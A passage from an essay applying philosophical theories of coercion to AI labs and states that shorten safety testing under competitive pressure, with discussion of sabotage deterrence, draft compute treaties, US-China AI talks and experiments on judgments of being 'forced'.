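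Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by preemption, and in 2026 the conflict with Iran raised the question of whether such pressure can produce a valid treaty. By July, after months of fighting and a naval blockade, the two governments had reportedly agreed on a framework for sixty days of talks. Najandimanesh, who teaches international law in Tehran, cites American warnings that a refusal could bring attacks on refineries, bridges and power plants, and argues that such statements could help show that force procured any final treaty. But Najandimanesh says little about whether the force was lawful, so a reader who thinks the United States was defending itself could accept the article's whole account of causation and still consider such a treaty valid.

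This is a problem for the hope that deterrence will lead to cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats of sabotage could push reluctant states into agreements on verification. If those threats are unlawful uses of armed force, the agreements could be void from the start, and A could not make them binding merely by going along with them later. Rasmussen argues that approval by the UN Security Council can sometimes make such a treaty valid, though other lawyers dispute this. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so both would have to consent.

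A freely signed treaty would avoid the problem by changing what the parties owe one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. The coalition could disrupt forbidden projects if other measures failed. A state that signed and then secretly broke the limit could hardly complain that a threat to enforce the treaty put it below its moral baseline. A non-signatory could still make that complaint, unless its program was wrongful for some other reason.

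### What the United States and China have agreed

So far the two governments have accepted much less. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure restricts what models a country may train.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe any, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China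 leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

A spoken promise can still bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held Norway to his promise. But Ihlen had recorded his words in a note, so the judges knew what he had promised. Nobody has published a comparable record for Shenzhen, and Bessent's summary does not specify what counts as involvement or which decisions are military.

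If Bessent's account is accurate, the United States and China may have a tacit limit of the kind Walzer had in mind. Either state would then give the other a legitimate grievance if it let an AI system order an attack with no human involved. The limit would not cover training larger models, automating AI research or cutting safety tests. Both states keep the liberty to do these things that the Nicaragua judgment describes, subject to any duty that arises from the danger itself.

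### Whether a state has fewer alternatives than a company

The choice condition must be applied separately to the state that faces sabotage and to the state that says it was forced to race. State A, threatened with attacks on its data centers, can satisfy the condition fairly easily. If it gives in, it stops its own project and loses money and influence, but it does not endanger anyone else. It could instead harden its facilities or threaten to retaliate, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, but both take time and threatening to retaliate could start a war. If State B intends to carry out its threat, A may well have no reasonable alternative to stopping.

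State B's leaders, who waived safety tests because A was ahead, have a harder case to make. They gave up protections for their own citizens and for everyone else, so only a very serious threat could leave them no reasonable alternative. They also can't point to a proposal from A that pushed them to waive the tests, since A is very unlikely to have told B to develop AI faster.

They might reply that states have fewer alternatives than companies. Lab B could ask a regulator for help or leave the frontier, and its employees could find other jobs. A state cannot leave its region, and it may lose its independence. Walzer similarly argued that because states have no police to call, they are probably "forced to fight" sooner than a person in a settled society would be. The Security Council is a poor substitute for police when the state that B fears can veto its decisions.

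That argument supports some emergency measures better than others. Walzer was asking when a state may resist an enemy that is about to injure it. Skipping tests on its own models helps B resist A only by keeping B close enough to A to deter it, and a model that B cannot control could injure B as badly as A would. Even if B had good reason to fear A, it would have to explain why it cut the tests rather than its spending on other things.

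States also have options that no company has. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and prepare their societies to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of a race. A nuclear power can protect its ability to retaliate, which might deter A even if A had better AI. B could take most of these measures while continuing to test its models. Mazarr's proposal to keep investing is less helpful to B's critics, because B's leaders say they were trying to keep up with A.

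How good these alternatives are depends on how quickly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give B time to adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could open a large gap within months or a few years. If they are right, B's defenses might stop working before it could improve them. B's leaders would then have a better case for hurrying, but they would be rushing to build the kind of system that is hardest to control.

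A treaty would relieve the pressure on both states, but neither can conclude one alone. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist. They also estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is a reason to doubt that stopping alone would prevent superintelligence. But a country with a six-month lead could spend several months on testing and still be ahead, so its leaders could not say that their rival had left them no time.

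A country without nuclear weapons or a large AI industry has far fewer options, because it cannot deter A and has little to offer in a negotiation. If A demanded a military base in the country or access to its citizens' data, and threatened to attack its power grid with AI, both of Wertheimer's conditions would probably hold. Such a country can rarely claim that it was forced to cut its safety tests, because it has no frontier models to test.

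## Applying non-moralized theories to the same facts

On Wertheimer's theory, Lab A does not coerce Lab B merely by building a better model, and State A does not coerce State B merely by backing a better AI program. On a non-moralized theory, Lab B's managers could be right that Lab A coerced them, even if Lab A did nothing wrong.

Four cases bring out the differences between these theories. In each of them, B would suffer heavy losses if it did not change course.

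- **Silent scaling.** Lab A releases a stronger model without contacting Lab B, which cuts its safety test from six months to six weeks.
- **The promise.** Lab A tells Lab B that it will stop scaling only if B stops too, and B stops.
- **The chip demand.** Lab A rents B the chips on which B trains its models, under a contract that ends in February. A says it will renew only if B has its new model on sale by March, and B cuts its test to keep the chips. A never promised B anything beyond February.
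- **The state program.** Companies in State A, with their government's support, train the world's most capable models. A asks nothing of State B, which waives its own safety tests to keep up.

Suppose also that A is morally free to scale in every case. Then none of the four is coercion on Wertheimer's theory.

### Expected and unexpected scaling

The smallest change to Wertheimer's theory is to replace the moral baseline with the predictive one and compare A's proposals with what B could expect.

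Suppose Lab A has released a stronger model every March for three years, and Lab B has planned for another. When the model arrives, B is no worse off than it expected. But if A makes a surprise breakthrough and releases in January, B loses two months of sales it was counting on. A still hasn't threatened B, because it hasn't proposed anything. But the difference between the two cases may explain why a sudden acceleration feels more like coercion than a steady pace, even a fast one.

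Expectations are an awkward standard for AI because people disagree about what will happen. A's engineers may have seen test results that made them expect a January release while B's managers were still planning for March. The standard also favors developers with a bad reputation. If everyone expects a reckless lab to rush, its rushing leaves nobody worse off than expected, but a careful lab that speeds up to the same pace does leave others worse off than they expected.

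Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, pointed out that the predictive baseline is not the only morally neutral one. We can tell that a robber is threatening his victim by asking what she could have done if he had not made his proposal, even if we don't know how he has treated her in the past. Lab A's promise is an offer on both baselines.

Not everyone who avoids moral baselines would agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gorr accepted that offering to give up a habit for a fee is coercive if the other person severely dislikes the habit. On his view, if Jones can't stand Smith's television watching, Smith coerces Jones by offering to change it for money. Lab A's promise has the same form, except that B would give up its own project instead of money. Gorr would probably call the promise coercive if B disliked A's scaling enough.

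The predictive baseline does change the verdict on the chip demand. If B expected A to renew on the usual terms, then A's proposal would leave B worse off than expected, and it is a threat. Zimmerman discusses a similar example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and we may suppose that justice favors admitting more women, but Zimmerman still thought the threat coercive. Lab A likewise threatens to withdraw something it was free to withdraw. If A had told B the previous autumn that it would not renew, B would have expected to lose the chips, and the same proposal in February would have been an offer.

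### Keeping someone from a better situation

Zimmerman wanted to know whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. He thought moralized theories made this question pointless, because people would first have to agree on whether capitalism was just, and after that nobody would care whether it was also coercive. He also thought coercion is normally wrong because it takes away freedom, so he looked for a definition that referred to freedom but not justice.

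On his account, an offer can be coercive even if its recipient is glad to get it. For the offer to be coercive, there must be a feasible alternative that she would strongly prefer to her situation before the offer, and the person making the offer must be preventing her from having that alternative.

Zimmerman illustrated this with an island that has two factories, both with terrible jobs. The owner of one factory kidnaps a worker from the mainland, where better jobs are available, and leaves him on the beach, planning to offer him a job the next day so that he won't starve. The owner of the other factory gets there first and makes the same offer. Both owners may be exploiting the worker, but Zimmerman thought only the kidnapper's offer would be coercive, because only the kidnapper is keeping the worker from a better job.

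Kidnapping is obviously wrong, so the example could also fit a moralized theory. An editor suggested a case to Zimmerman that separates the two kinds of theory. A man steals a car and comes to depend on it for his living. Years later the owner finds the car, takes it back, and offers to return it if the thief will do some unpleasant work. The owner is within his rights, but he has removed the thief from a situation that the thief strongly prefers. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether this was coercion. He was prepared to let his theory overrule a few intuitions if it gave the best explanation of why coercion is wrong.

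His conditions apply to offers, so they don't cover silent scaling or the state program, in which A offers nothing. The promise is a harder case. B would strongly prefer that A not scale at all, and A's continued scaling is A's own doing, but it is unclear whether this counts as preventing B from having what it wants.

A critic raised a similar problem about the island. The second factory owner also keeps the worker from something he would prefer, by not letting him take over the factory. Zimmerman responded by tightening the condition, so that an offer is coercive only if the person making it stops the recipient from reaching the better situation through his own efforts or with help from others. B's own efforts cannot make A stop scaling, so A is only declining to give B something, and the promise is not coercive on this account.

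The answer could change if A has kept B from a feasible situation that B strongly preferred. Suppose B and several other labs had nearly persuaded lawmakers to require six months of testing from every lab, and A's lobbyists defeated the bill. Zimmerman gives the example of employers who prevent workers from getting better terms by breaking unions or resisting safety regulations. If A then offered to stop only if B did, its offer could be coercive.

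His penicillin example is the most useful one for the chip demand. Someone who quietly buys up the world's supply and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price coerces the patient. If an accident destroys everyone else's penicillin and the owner of the remaining stock charges the same price, he exploits the patient without coercing him. By this reasoning, A coerces B if it bought up the chips that B could otherwise have rented. If chips are scarce only because factories cannot make enough, A exploits B without coercing it.

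A's purpose in buying the chips may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to let him plead guilty to possession. One has strong evidence and thinks of the deal only afterward. The other has a weak case and brings the more serious charge to frighten the man into a plea. Zimmerman thought only the second prosecutor's offer was coercive, though he was unsure whether such an intention was always necessary. A lab that bought chips for its own training and later noticed that B had no alternative resembles the prosecutor with strong evidence.

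### Bargaining power

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, used a much broader idea of coercion. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) responded to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise leave most economic decisions to the market. Hale argued that the market was already full of compulsion.

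Hale's simplest example is a bag of peanuts. The law forbids anyone to eat them without the owner's consent, and a customer pays five cents to escape that restriction, which the owner could have kept in place. The same laws have more serious effects on a worker with no property, who has to work for an owner because he may not eat other people's food or farm their land. But workers have their own weapon, the refusal to work, and employers who pay high wages do so to avoid it. Hale concluded that income is the price people receive for not using their coercive weapons against one another.

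Hale's account does not require wrongfulness, and it treats many ordinary promises as having the same effect as threats. But it may not imply that Lab A coerces B whenever it takes B's customers, because Hale kept one restriction, which he illustrated by comparing an employer who pays high wages with a slave owner who feeds his slaves so that they can work. The slave owner may resent the expense, but he is giving in to a fact of nature, whereas the employer is giving in to what other people want and have the power to insist on.

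In the silent scaling case, B gives in to its customers, who want a stronger model soon and can take their money elsewhere. B does not give in to A, because A has no wish for B to shorten its test. Hale listed the power to withhold cash among customers' weapons, and A's release strengthens that power by giving them somewhere else to go. On this account, B's managers can therefore say that someone coerced them, but they are wrong to blame A. The same reasoning covers investors who threaten to withdraw their money.

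Hale also discussed a case close to Lab A's promise, in which one person pays another to keep out of a business. He said people find it absurd to call this a payment under threat, unless the recipient had planned to enter the business only to get paid. Hale suspected that they were judging whether the recipient deserved the money, which he thought had no bearing on whether the payment was coerced. On this view, if A and B each give up their own project to make the other stop, each coerces the other.

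On Hale's theory, the chip demand is clearly coercive, because A is using its power over something B needs to get B to do what A wants. The original contract was coercive in the same sense, because B paid A for permission to use A's chips. State A's program is not coercive as long as A asks for nothing, but it would become so if A started trading access to its models for concessions. Any pressure B applied in return would also be coercive.

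On this view, a law requiring every lab to test for six months would not introduce coercion into a free market. Hale argued that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would transfer the power to constrain people without adding to it. A testing law would similarly replace some of the customers' demands with a regulator's.

### Enforcement power

Before the 1960s, philosophers usually connected coercion with force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coercion in this sense as the use of the kind of power that states and other forceful or violent agents have. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues for returning to this older idea.

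On Anderson's account, a coercer has a large advantage in power over someone and uses it to restrict what that person can do, either directly, such as by locking her up, or by threatening to. Imprisonment is one of the clearest examples of coercion on this view, even though a prisoner need not receive a proposal or make any choice. This enforcement approach also doesn't need a baseline, because it focuses on the coercer's power and how he uses it. Anderson's earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, explains that theories typically need a baseline when they define coercion by how a threat changes its recipient's situation.

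Anderson requires neither a wrong nor a proposal, but he still would not say that Lab A coerces B by scaling. A's model makes a long test less attractive to B but doesn't stop B from running one. Anderson thinks it is normal for people to make one another's choices less attractive, as teachers do when they take off marks for late work and customers do when they threaten to leave a shop that raises its prices. The promise isn't coercive either, because A has no power to shut B down if B refuses.

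Whether the chip demand is coercive on Anderson's account depends on how much of the supply A controls. Anderson accepts that an economic threat can be coercive if one company, or a few acting together, can keep someone from getting goods needed for a wide range of activities or for a few crucial ones. He thinks such situations are fairly rare. A can halt B's work if B has no other source of chips, but losing A's chips is only an inconvenience if several other companies would rent B comparable ones. Anderson also excludes cases in which the weaker party is responsible for its own weakness, so B would have less of a claim to have been coerced if it had relied on a single supplier to save money and ignored warnings about the risk.

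For states, the important distinction is between having power and using it. Anderson gives the example of a large man and a small, unarmed woman, who can deal with each other as equals if he gives her real assurance that he won't use his strength against her. If he shows that he is willing to use it, his strength can affect everything that happens between them. State A does not coerce B just by having AI that could disable B's power grid, but it probably does if its officials start mentioning the grid during trade negotiations.

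Anderson also considers a weakling who builds up his muscles until the local bully leaves him alone. The bully has changed his behavior, but the weakling has not coerced him if he was only preparing to fend off attacks. An AI program that protects a country's networks is similar.

Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project are coercive on this account, even if they are justified. Anderson would describe a threat made in self-defense against an unjust attacker as justified coercion. A follower of Wertheimer might not call such a threat coercive, but could still agree with Anderson about everything the threatening state is permitted to do.

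The account also implies that the market does not force companies to do things in the way the law does, though B's managers may assume it does. Anderson counts even a small parking fine as coercive, because a state that meets resistance can impose heavier penalties and eventually restrict most of what the offender does. A legal requirement to test for six months would therefore coerce B even if the fine were low and B had intended to run the test anyway, whereas competition from A would not coerce B even if it bankrupted the company.

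### Foreseeable constraints on freedom

The political philosopher Laura Valentini proposed a still broader account in 2011, while writing about justice between countries. Some philosophers thought that questions of economic justice arise only where a state coerces its citizens. Valentini thought this view overlooked many other restrictions on freedom that need justifying, and she extended the word "coercion" to cover them. She acknowledged that she was not mainly trying to capture its ordinary meaning.

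On her definition, one agent coerces another by placing a non-trivial constraint on the other's freedom that the agent could have foreseen and avoided. The constraint is measured against how free the other would have been if the agent had not intervened. Threats and intentions are unnecessary. Someone who takes every precaution on an icy road but slips and knocks another person over does not coerce them, because the fall was unavoidable. A colleague who eats the last biscuit restricts other people's options too little to count. A chief executive who lays off half the staff does coerce them, but the coercion is justified if the layoffs are the only way to save the company.

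This definition fits silent scaling. A could foresee that its release would make rivals hurry, and it could have held the model back. Because of the release, B can no longer both test for six months and keep most of its business. Valentini's own examples of coercion include American and European farm subsidies, which put pressure on farmers in developing countries to sell their crops for less than they cost to grow. Those farmers are free to charge more if they are willing to lose customers, just as B is free to test for as long as it likes if it is willing to lose business. If the subsidies are coercive, A's release seems to be coercive too.

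However, A's release coerced B only if B would have been freer without it. If Lab C was going to release an equally strong model in the same week, B would have been in the same position whatever A did. Zimmerman noticed this problem in competitive labor markets, where taking away one employer's offer makes no difference because every other employer pays the same wage. He thought one could instead imagine a world without the whole practice of offering the market wage, provided one knew what that world would be like. For B, that means imagining an industry in which nobody scaled so quickly.

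Valentini's second definition covers such cases. A system of rules can be coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably constrains people's freedom, and she includes markets and informal practices among such systems. If every developer releases models as soon as it can, the practice constrains all of them, though each alone may make little difference. Responsibility then falls on everyone who supports the practice by going along with it.

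That includes B, if B also releases models as fast as it can when it is ahead. Valentini does not blame people who have no real choice about taking part in an unjust system, as long as they do what they reasonably can to correct it. B's managers would need to show that they had done so, for example by supporting a common testing rule.

Her account also covers the other three cases. A's promise gives B a new option, so it adds no constraint, but A's scaling already constrained B. The chip demand resembles the layoffs, because A takes away something that A itself had been providing. The state program resembles a case Valentini discusses, in which countries lower their taxes to keep investors from moving abroad and so have less money for social programs. No government orders another to do this. State B waives its safety tests under similar pressure, and A's government could have foreseen that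 B might do so.

### What changes the verdicts

The table compares these theories with Wertheimer's. It assumes that B expected A to keep scaling and to renew the chip contract, and it uses Zimmerman's tightened condition.

| Theory | Silent scaling | The promise | The chip demand | The state program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | No | No | No | No |
| Predictive baseline | No | No | Yes | No |
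| Zimmerman | No | No, unless A blocked a common slowdown | Only if A cut off B's other sources | No |
| Hale | Not by A, but by B's customers | Yes, in both directions | Yes | No, until A makes a demand |
| Anderson | No | No | Only if A controls a crucial supply | No, unless A uses or threatens to use its power against B |
| Valentini | Yes | Yes, because of the scaling | Yes | Yes |

Dropping the requirement of wrongfulness changes some of the four verdicts in the table, even when the requirement of a proposal is kept. The predictive baseline changes one. Hale's account goes further in the same direction and changes two, the promise and the chip demand, which are the cases where A wants something from B. Only Valentini's account, which also drops the requirement of a proposal, makes A a coercer in the cases where A asks for nothing.

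But dropping the proposal requirement would not be enough by itself. Under a theory without that requirement, A might coerce B whenever A wrongfully leaves B no reasonable alternative, whether or not A has said anything. Ordinary scaling still would not be coercive, because it is not wrongful. Silent scaling meets neither of Wertheimer's requirements for A's conduct, so B needs a theory without either.

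Dropping the requirements of a proposal and a wrong may not change the verdict. Anderson requires neither, but he agrees with Wertheimer about silent scaling because he requires a kind of power that A lacks. Valentini requires only a foreseeable and avoidable constraint, which almost any successful company imposes on its rivals. The verdict therefore depends at least as much on what a theorist substitutes for these requirements as on which ones the theorist drops.

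The count of verdicts in four invented cases is also weak evidence of how often the theories would differ in practice. Companies compete every day without making demands of one another, so a theory like Valentini's would differ from Wertheimer's far more often than a theory that only changed the baseline would.

### If nearly all competition is coercive

An obvious objection to the broadest theories is that they count almost everything as coercion. On Valentini's definition, a bakery coerces a competitor across the street if it foreseeably takes most of the competitor's customers. Hale finds coercion in every sale. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends markets, argues in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that Hale's reasoning applies to people's bodies as well as to their property. The law lets a person refuse to donate a kidney, just as it lets an owner refuse to share peanuts. On Hale's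 view, someone who refuses would be coercing the dying patient who needs the kidney. Zwolinski says that if coercion is everywhere, we cannot use the concept to decide which arrangements to criticize.

Hale's answer was that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He thought people often refused to see innocent acts as coercive because the word sounded like an accusation. Valentini similarly accepts that a democracy coerces a would-be dictator, who would be freer if he were in charge. It follows only that we owe him a justification, which is easy to give. Lab A could try to justify its release by pointing to what its users gain, though that would be harder if the model were dangerous.

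This answer lets the broad theories avoid absurd results, but it makes them less useful to B's managers, who would still have to argue separately that A was to blame.

Showing that A coerced B would not excuse B either. Zimmerman considered why a person under threat can plead duress more easily for lying than for killing. He preferred to say that both are coerced, not just the liar, but that the killer had a strong obligation to resist. Similarly, B could be coerced into cutting its test and still have a duty to run it. Anderson also concedes that his approach needs further principles to explain how coercion affects responsibility.

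Zwolinski proposes keeping a non-moralized definition of coercion and judging how much each instance matters. In *Are Markets Coercive?* he worries much more about company towns and employers who face no competition for workers than about competitive markets with a decent safety net. By that standard, a demand from the only company that can supply B with chips is more troubling than B losing customers to a better model, even if both are coercive.

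## Choosing a theory when the verdicts differ

On Valentini's theory, but not on Wertheimer's, Lab A coerces Lab B by silently releasing a better model. Which theory to use depends on what someone hopes to achieve by saying that A coerced B. B's managers want people to excuse them for cutting their safety test. A regulator or a journalist may want to blame A. If B made a deal with A under pressure, B may want to get out of it.

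### Blame, excuses and agreements

The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman argued in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002) that people use coercion claims for two purposes. Sometimes they mean that the person who made a proposal acted wrongly, and sometimes that the person who gave in should be treated differently, for example by being excused or released from a promise. Berman thought both were moral claims but needed different tests.

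Someone who wants to blame A can ignore how B responded. Suppose A threatens to corrupt B's training data unless B stops lobbying for mandatory tests, and B carries on lobbying. A's threat was wrong, even though it failed, because corrupting the data would be wrong, so Wertheimer's choice condition is irrelevant here. If A scales without making a threat, its critics have to show that scaling is reckless or wrong in some other way. Calling it coercion in Valentini's sense does not show this, because on her theory coercion can be justified.

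Whether to excuse B depends on what B faced and what it did to escape. Suppose a flood, rather than A's release, had cost B so much money that it had to bring out its model within six weeks or shut down. If we would excuse B for cutting its test after the flood, we should excuse it for the same cut after A's lawful release, since B stood to lose as much and gave up the same testing. English criminal law has a defense, called duress of circumstances, for people who break the law to escape a danger that comes without a demand. The public loses the same protection whether B is a victim of wrongdoing or of bad luck, though one might feel that a victim of wrongdoing deserves more leniency.

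So Wertheimer's proposal condition is a poor test of whether to excuse B. His choice condition is better because it covers what B gave up. B's managers could in principle be excused without showing that A did anything wrong. But that excuse would not make A responsible for the cut, just as nobody would be responsible for the flood.

Wrongdoing matters most when B wants to get out of an agreement. The philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines a customer pressuring the owner of a struggling nightclub to let him into the VIP area. In one case, the customer says he will stop coming if the owner refuses. In the other, he says he will spread false rumors about the club. Either would cost the club $1,000, and the owner gives in both times. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second.

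Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, agree, and explain the difference by looking at the customer. Holding someone to an agreement means claiming authority over them, and a person who gets consent by breaking the rules for obtaining it loses that authority. On this view, A could hold B to a deal A won by refusing to renew an expired chip contract, but not to one A won by threatening to lie about B's security.

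They also quote a practical argument from a 2012 paper by Wertheimer. People in desperate situations need to be able to make binding agreements. A cancer patient wants her consent to surgery to count, even though she would never have chosen to need it. Similarly, if every agreement made under heavy pressure were void, a lab running out of chips could not make a binding promise to pay for more, and suppliers would have little reason to help it. This is a good reason not to use a theory as broad as Hale's to decide which contracts stand.

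Kiener and Patterson disagree with Wertheimer about whether someone who could reasonably refuse a demand can still be coerced by it. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a part to meet the deadline on a government contract, and its supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would hurt the manufacturer about as much as missing the deadline, so it could reasonably refuse. They still consider this coercion, because both options are terrible and the supplier is exploiting the emergency.

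The example is convincing if the supplier had already promised the part at the old price. A company that then pays the higher price should get its money back, even if it could reasonably have refused. If the supplier had promised nothing, the case looks more like hard bargaining, and many judges would enforce the deal. So when the question is whether an agreement stands, a clear wrong may make up for a weak showing on the choice condition.

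An agreement can be invalid even without a threat. Dougherty imagines someone who knows he will lose control and smash another person's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He tells her this only as a warning, but if she agrees in order to save her glasses, her consent is invalid. Similarly, if A honestly predicts it will break its supply contract unless B accepts new terms, B has grounds to challenge those terms even if A did not want to pressure B.

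### Cohen's prisoner

Moralized theories also must answer an objection from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nozick argued that a worker whose only alternative is starvation still chooses her job voluntarily if everyone who limited her options acted within their rights. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), Cohen pointed out that by this reasoning a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to stay in prison. That is absurd, because the prisoner cannot leave even if the sentence is just.

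A defender of Wertheimer can reply that his theory is about proposals, and locking a prisoner's door is not a proposal. This is true, but the same problem arises when there is a proposal. Suppose a judge justly sentences a woman to house arrest and tells her that she will go to jail if she leaves. The judge has made a proposal and has not wronged her, yet she is plainly forced to stay at home.

A more convincing reply is that we use "forced" to answer different questions in different conversations. Wertheimer himself thought that the right baseline depends on what is at issue. If we want to know how free the woman is, we can see that she is forced to stay at home without any moral theory. To decide whether her situation cancels a promise, we also have to ask whether the pressure on her was legitimate.

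The 1978 US Supreme Court case *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* shows why the two questions need separate answers. A prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison if Paul Hayes pleaded guilty to forgery. If Hayes refused, the prosecutor would charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence. Hayes refused and got life. The Court accepted the threat because the prosecutor was entitled to bring the extra charge. Someone can think the Court was right and still say the prosecutor put Hayes under enormous pressure.

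Cohen's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks a moralized theory covers everything we mean by "forced", but it does not show that such a theory is wrong about consent or blame. B's managers can accept Cohen's point and say, perhaps truly, that the market forced them to hurry, but they would need another argument to blame A. A government that wants to know whether companies can test their models and still compete should listen to the managers, and it will find a non-moralized theory more useful than Wertheimer's.

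### The charge of circularity

Another objection is that moralized theories are circular. If a threat counts as coercive only when it is wrong, then its being coercive can't explain why it is wrong, though people often say it does. The philosopher Stephen White raises a version of this problem in *On the moral objection to coercion*. He suspects that coercion cancels consent because it is an impermissible way to get someone to agree, a view he finds in Wertheimer. But if so, he says, we can't also explain why coercion is wrong by the fact that it cancels consent.

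Wertheimer's theory is not circular when the threatened act is wrong in itself. A robber would wrong a pedestrian by shooting her because she has a right to live, and we can explain that right without mentioning coercion. The theory then uses this wrong to reach a separate conclusion, that she did not really give him her wallet. Similarly, if A threatens to break its contract with B, we know why breaking a contract is wrong before we ask whether the threat was coercive.

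The reply is weaker when the threatened act is permissible. If a man threatens to report a woman's crimes unless she joins a clinical trial, reporting them would be permissible, so the wrong must lie in how he uses the option to report. If our only objection is that he is coercing her, the argument is circular. "Drop your lobbying or we release in January" raises the same problem if A is free to release in January. Wertheimer's theory needs some other account of what makes such proposals wrong.

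### What makes a threat wrong

Kiener's two employers illustrate that the size of the threatened loss does not settle whether a threat is wrong. In *The Possibility of Choice*, Pallikkathayil (2011) looks instead at what the victim is entitled to. A mugger takes away his victim's option of keeping both her money and her life, so when she hands over the money she is not exercising her authority over it, and her consent is invalid. But an employee isn't necessarily entitled to turn up late and keep his job.

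White has two objections to this account. One is that people often consent validly after losing an option they were entitled to. If an appraiser breaks a promise to visit a house on Thursday and proposes Wednesday instead, the owner can still validly agree to let her in on Wednesday.

His other objection is that a threat can be wrong even when the victim had no right to the combination of things it removes. A man at a bar threatens to pour beer on a woman's head if she sits down. He has taken away her option of sitting at the bar with dry hair. But he could have taken away the same option by sitting on the last free stool, and she would have had no complaint.

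A's silent release resembles taking the last stool. B may test for six months and may try to keep its customers, but it has no right to succeed at both. So on Pallikkathayil's account, when A releases a better model, it does not deprive B of anything B was entitled to. If A secretly sabotaged B's servers, it would take away an option B was entitled to, but White would still deny that this was coercion, because A would not be using the loss to get B to do something.

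In White's own account, a person who makes a wrongful threat pushes a responsibility onto someone else. A mugger is responsible for making sure that she doesn't shoot anyone. By telling her victim that she will shoot unless he pays, she makes that his responsibility. He now has to decide whether she commits a murder, and she has put him in that position to get his money.

This also explains why some threats to do permissible things are objectionable. Suppose Red knows that Gold is having an affair, and would be justified in telling Gold's spouse. Red still has a responsibility to weigh the pain this would cause against the reasons for telling. If he offers to keep quiet for money, he lets Gold's payment decide the matter instead. White thinks a threat to tell unless Gold confesses first would be much less objectionable, because it does not suggest that Red has stopped caring whether telling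 is justified.

White's distinction is useful for judging "I will keep scaling unless you stop." A is responsible for deciding whether its next model is safe enough to build. If A thinks that stopping alone would make no one safer because B would carry on, then B's conduct is relevant to that decision, and A's condition is like Red's demand that Gold confess. If A thinks the model is too dangerous to build whatever B does, A is handing B a decision that A should make itself. "I will keep scaling unless you withdraw your complaint about us" is worse, because whether B complains has nothing to do with whether A's model is safe.

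The account does not help B's managers if A has made no demand, because A has then not tried to make B responsible for A's conduct. If anyone has shifted responsibility, it is the managers, since it was their job to decide whether B's model was ready and they now say that A decided for them.

Other accounts of what is wrong with threats also give B little basis for objecting to silent scaling. According to *Why coercion is wrong when it's wrong*, a person who threatens to do something wrong gives himself a motive to do it. That requires an announcement, and a rival that scales silently makes none. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that coercion is objectionable because it subordinates its victim, as a mugger does by putting someone under his command. A supplier that tells B when to release its model comes closer to subordinating B than a rival that tells B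 nothing.

### Experiments on who was "forced"

Philosophers on both sides appeal to ordinary judgments about who forced whom, and psychologists have tested some of those judgments. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom* (2009), Phillips and Knobe adapted a case from Aristotle. They asked 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, about a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. Half read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the other half read that he threw his wife overboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that he was forced to do this, and the second group gave it 1.9.

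In a second study, 56 people read about a doctor whose chief of surgery orders him to prescribe a drug. They were more willing to say the hospital's rules forced him to prescribe it when the drug cured the patient (4.9) than when he knew it would kill her (2.9). A third study, of 60 people, suggested why. They were much more likely to say the doctor "did not really have the option" of disobeying when he saved the patient (5.5) than when he killed her (2.9). Phillips and Knobe concluded that when refusing is the right thing to do, people see it as a real option.

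By the same reasoning, people would be less willing to say that A's release forced B to cut its safety tests than that it forced B to cut its advertising. This pattern fits Wertheimer's choice condition, which also depends on the morality of what the pressured person did. It isn't evidence for his proposal condition, because the storm and the hospital's rules were the same in both versions of each story.

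Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, added a sailor to the ship. The captain orders him to throw cargo overboard in one version and passengers in the other. In the passenger version, people were more willing to say that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced, although the second statement seems to follow from the first. Young and Phillips attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people want to blame whichever of the two they are thinking about.

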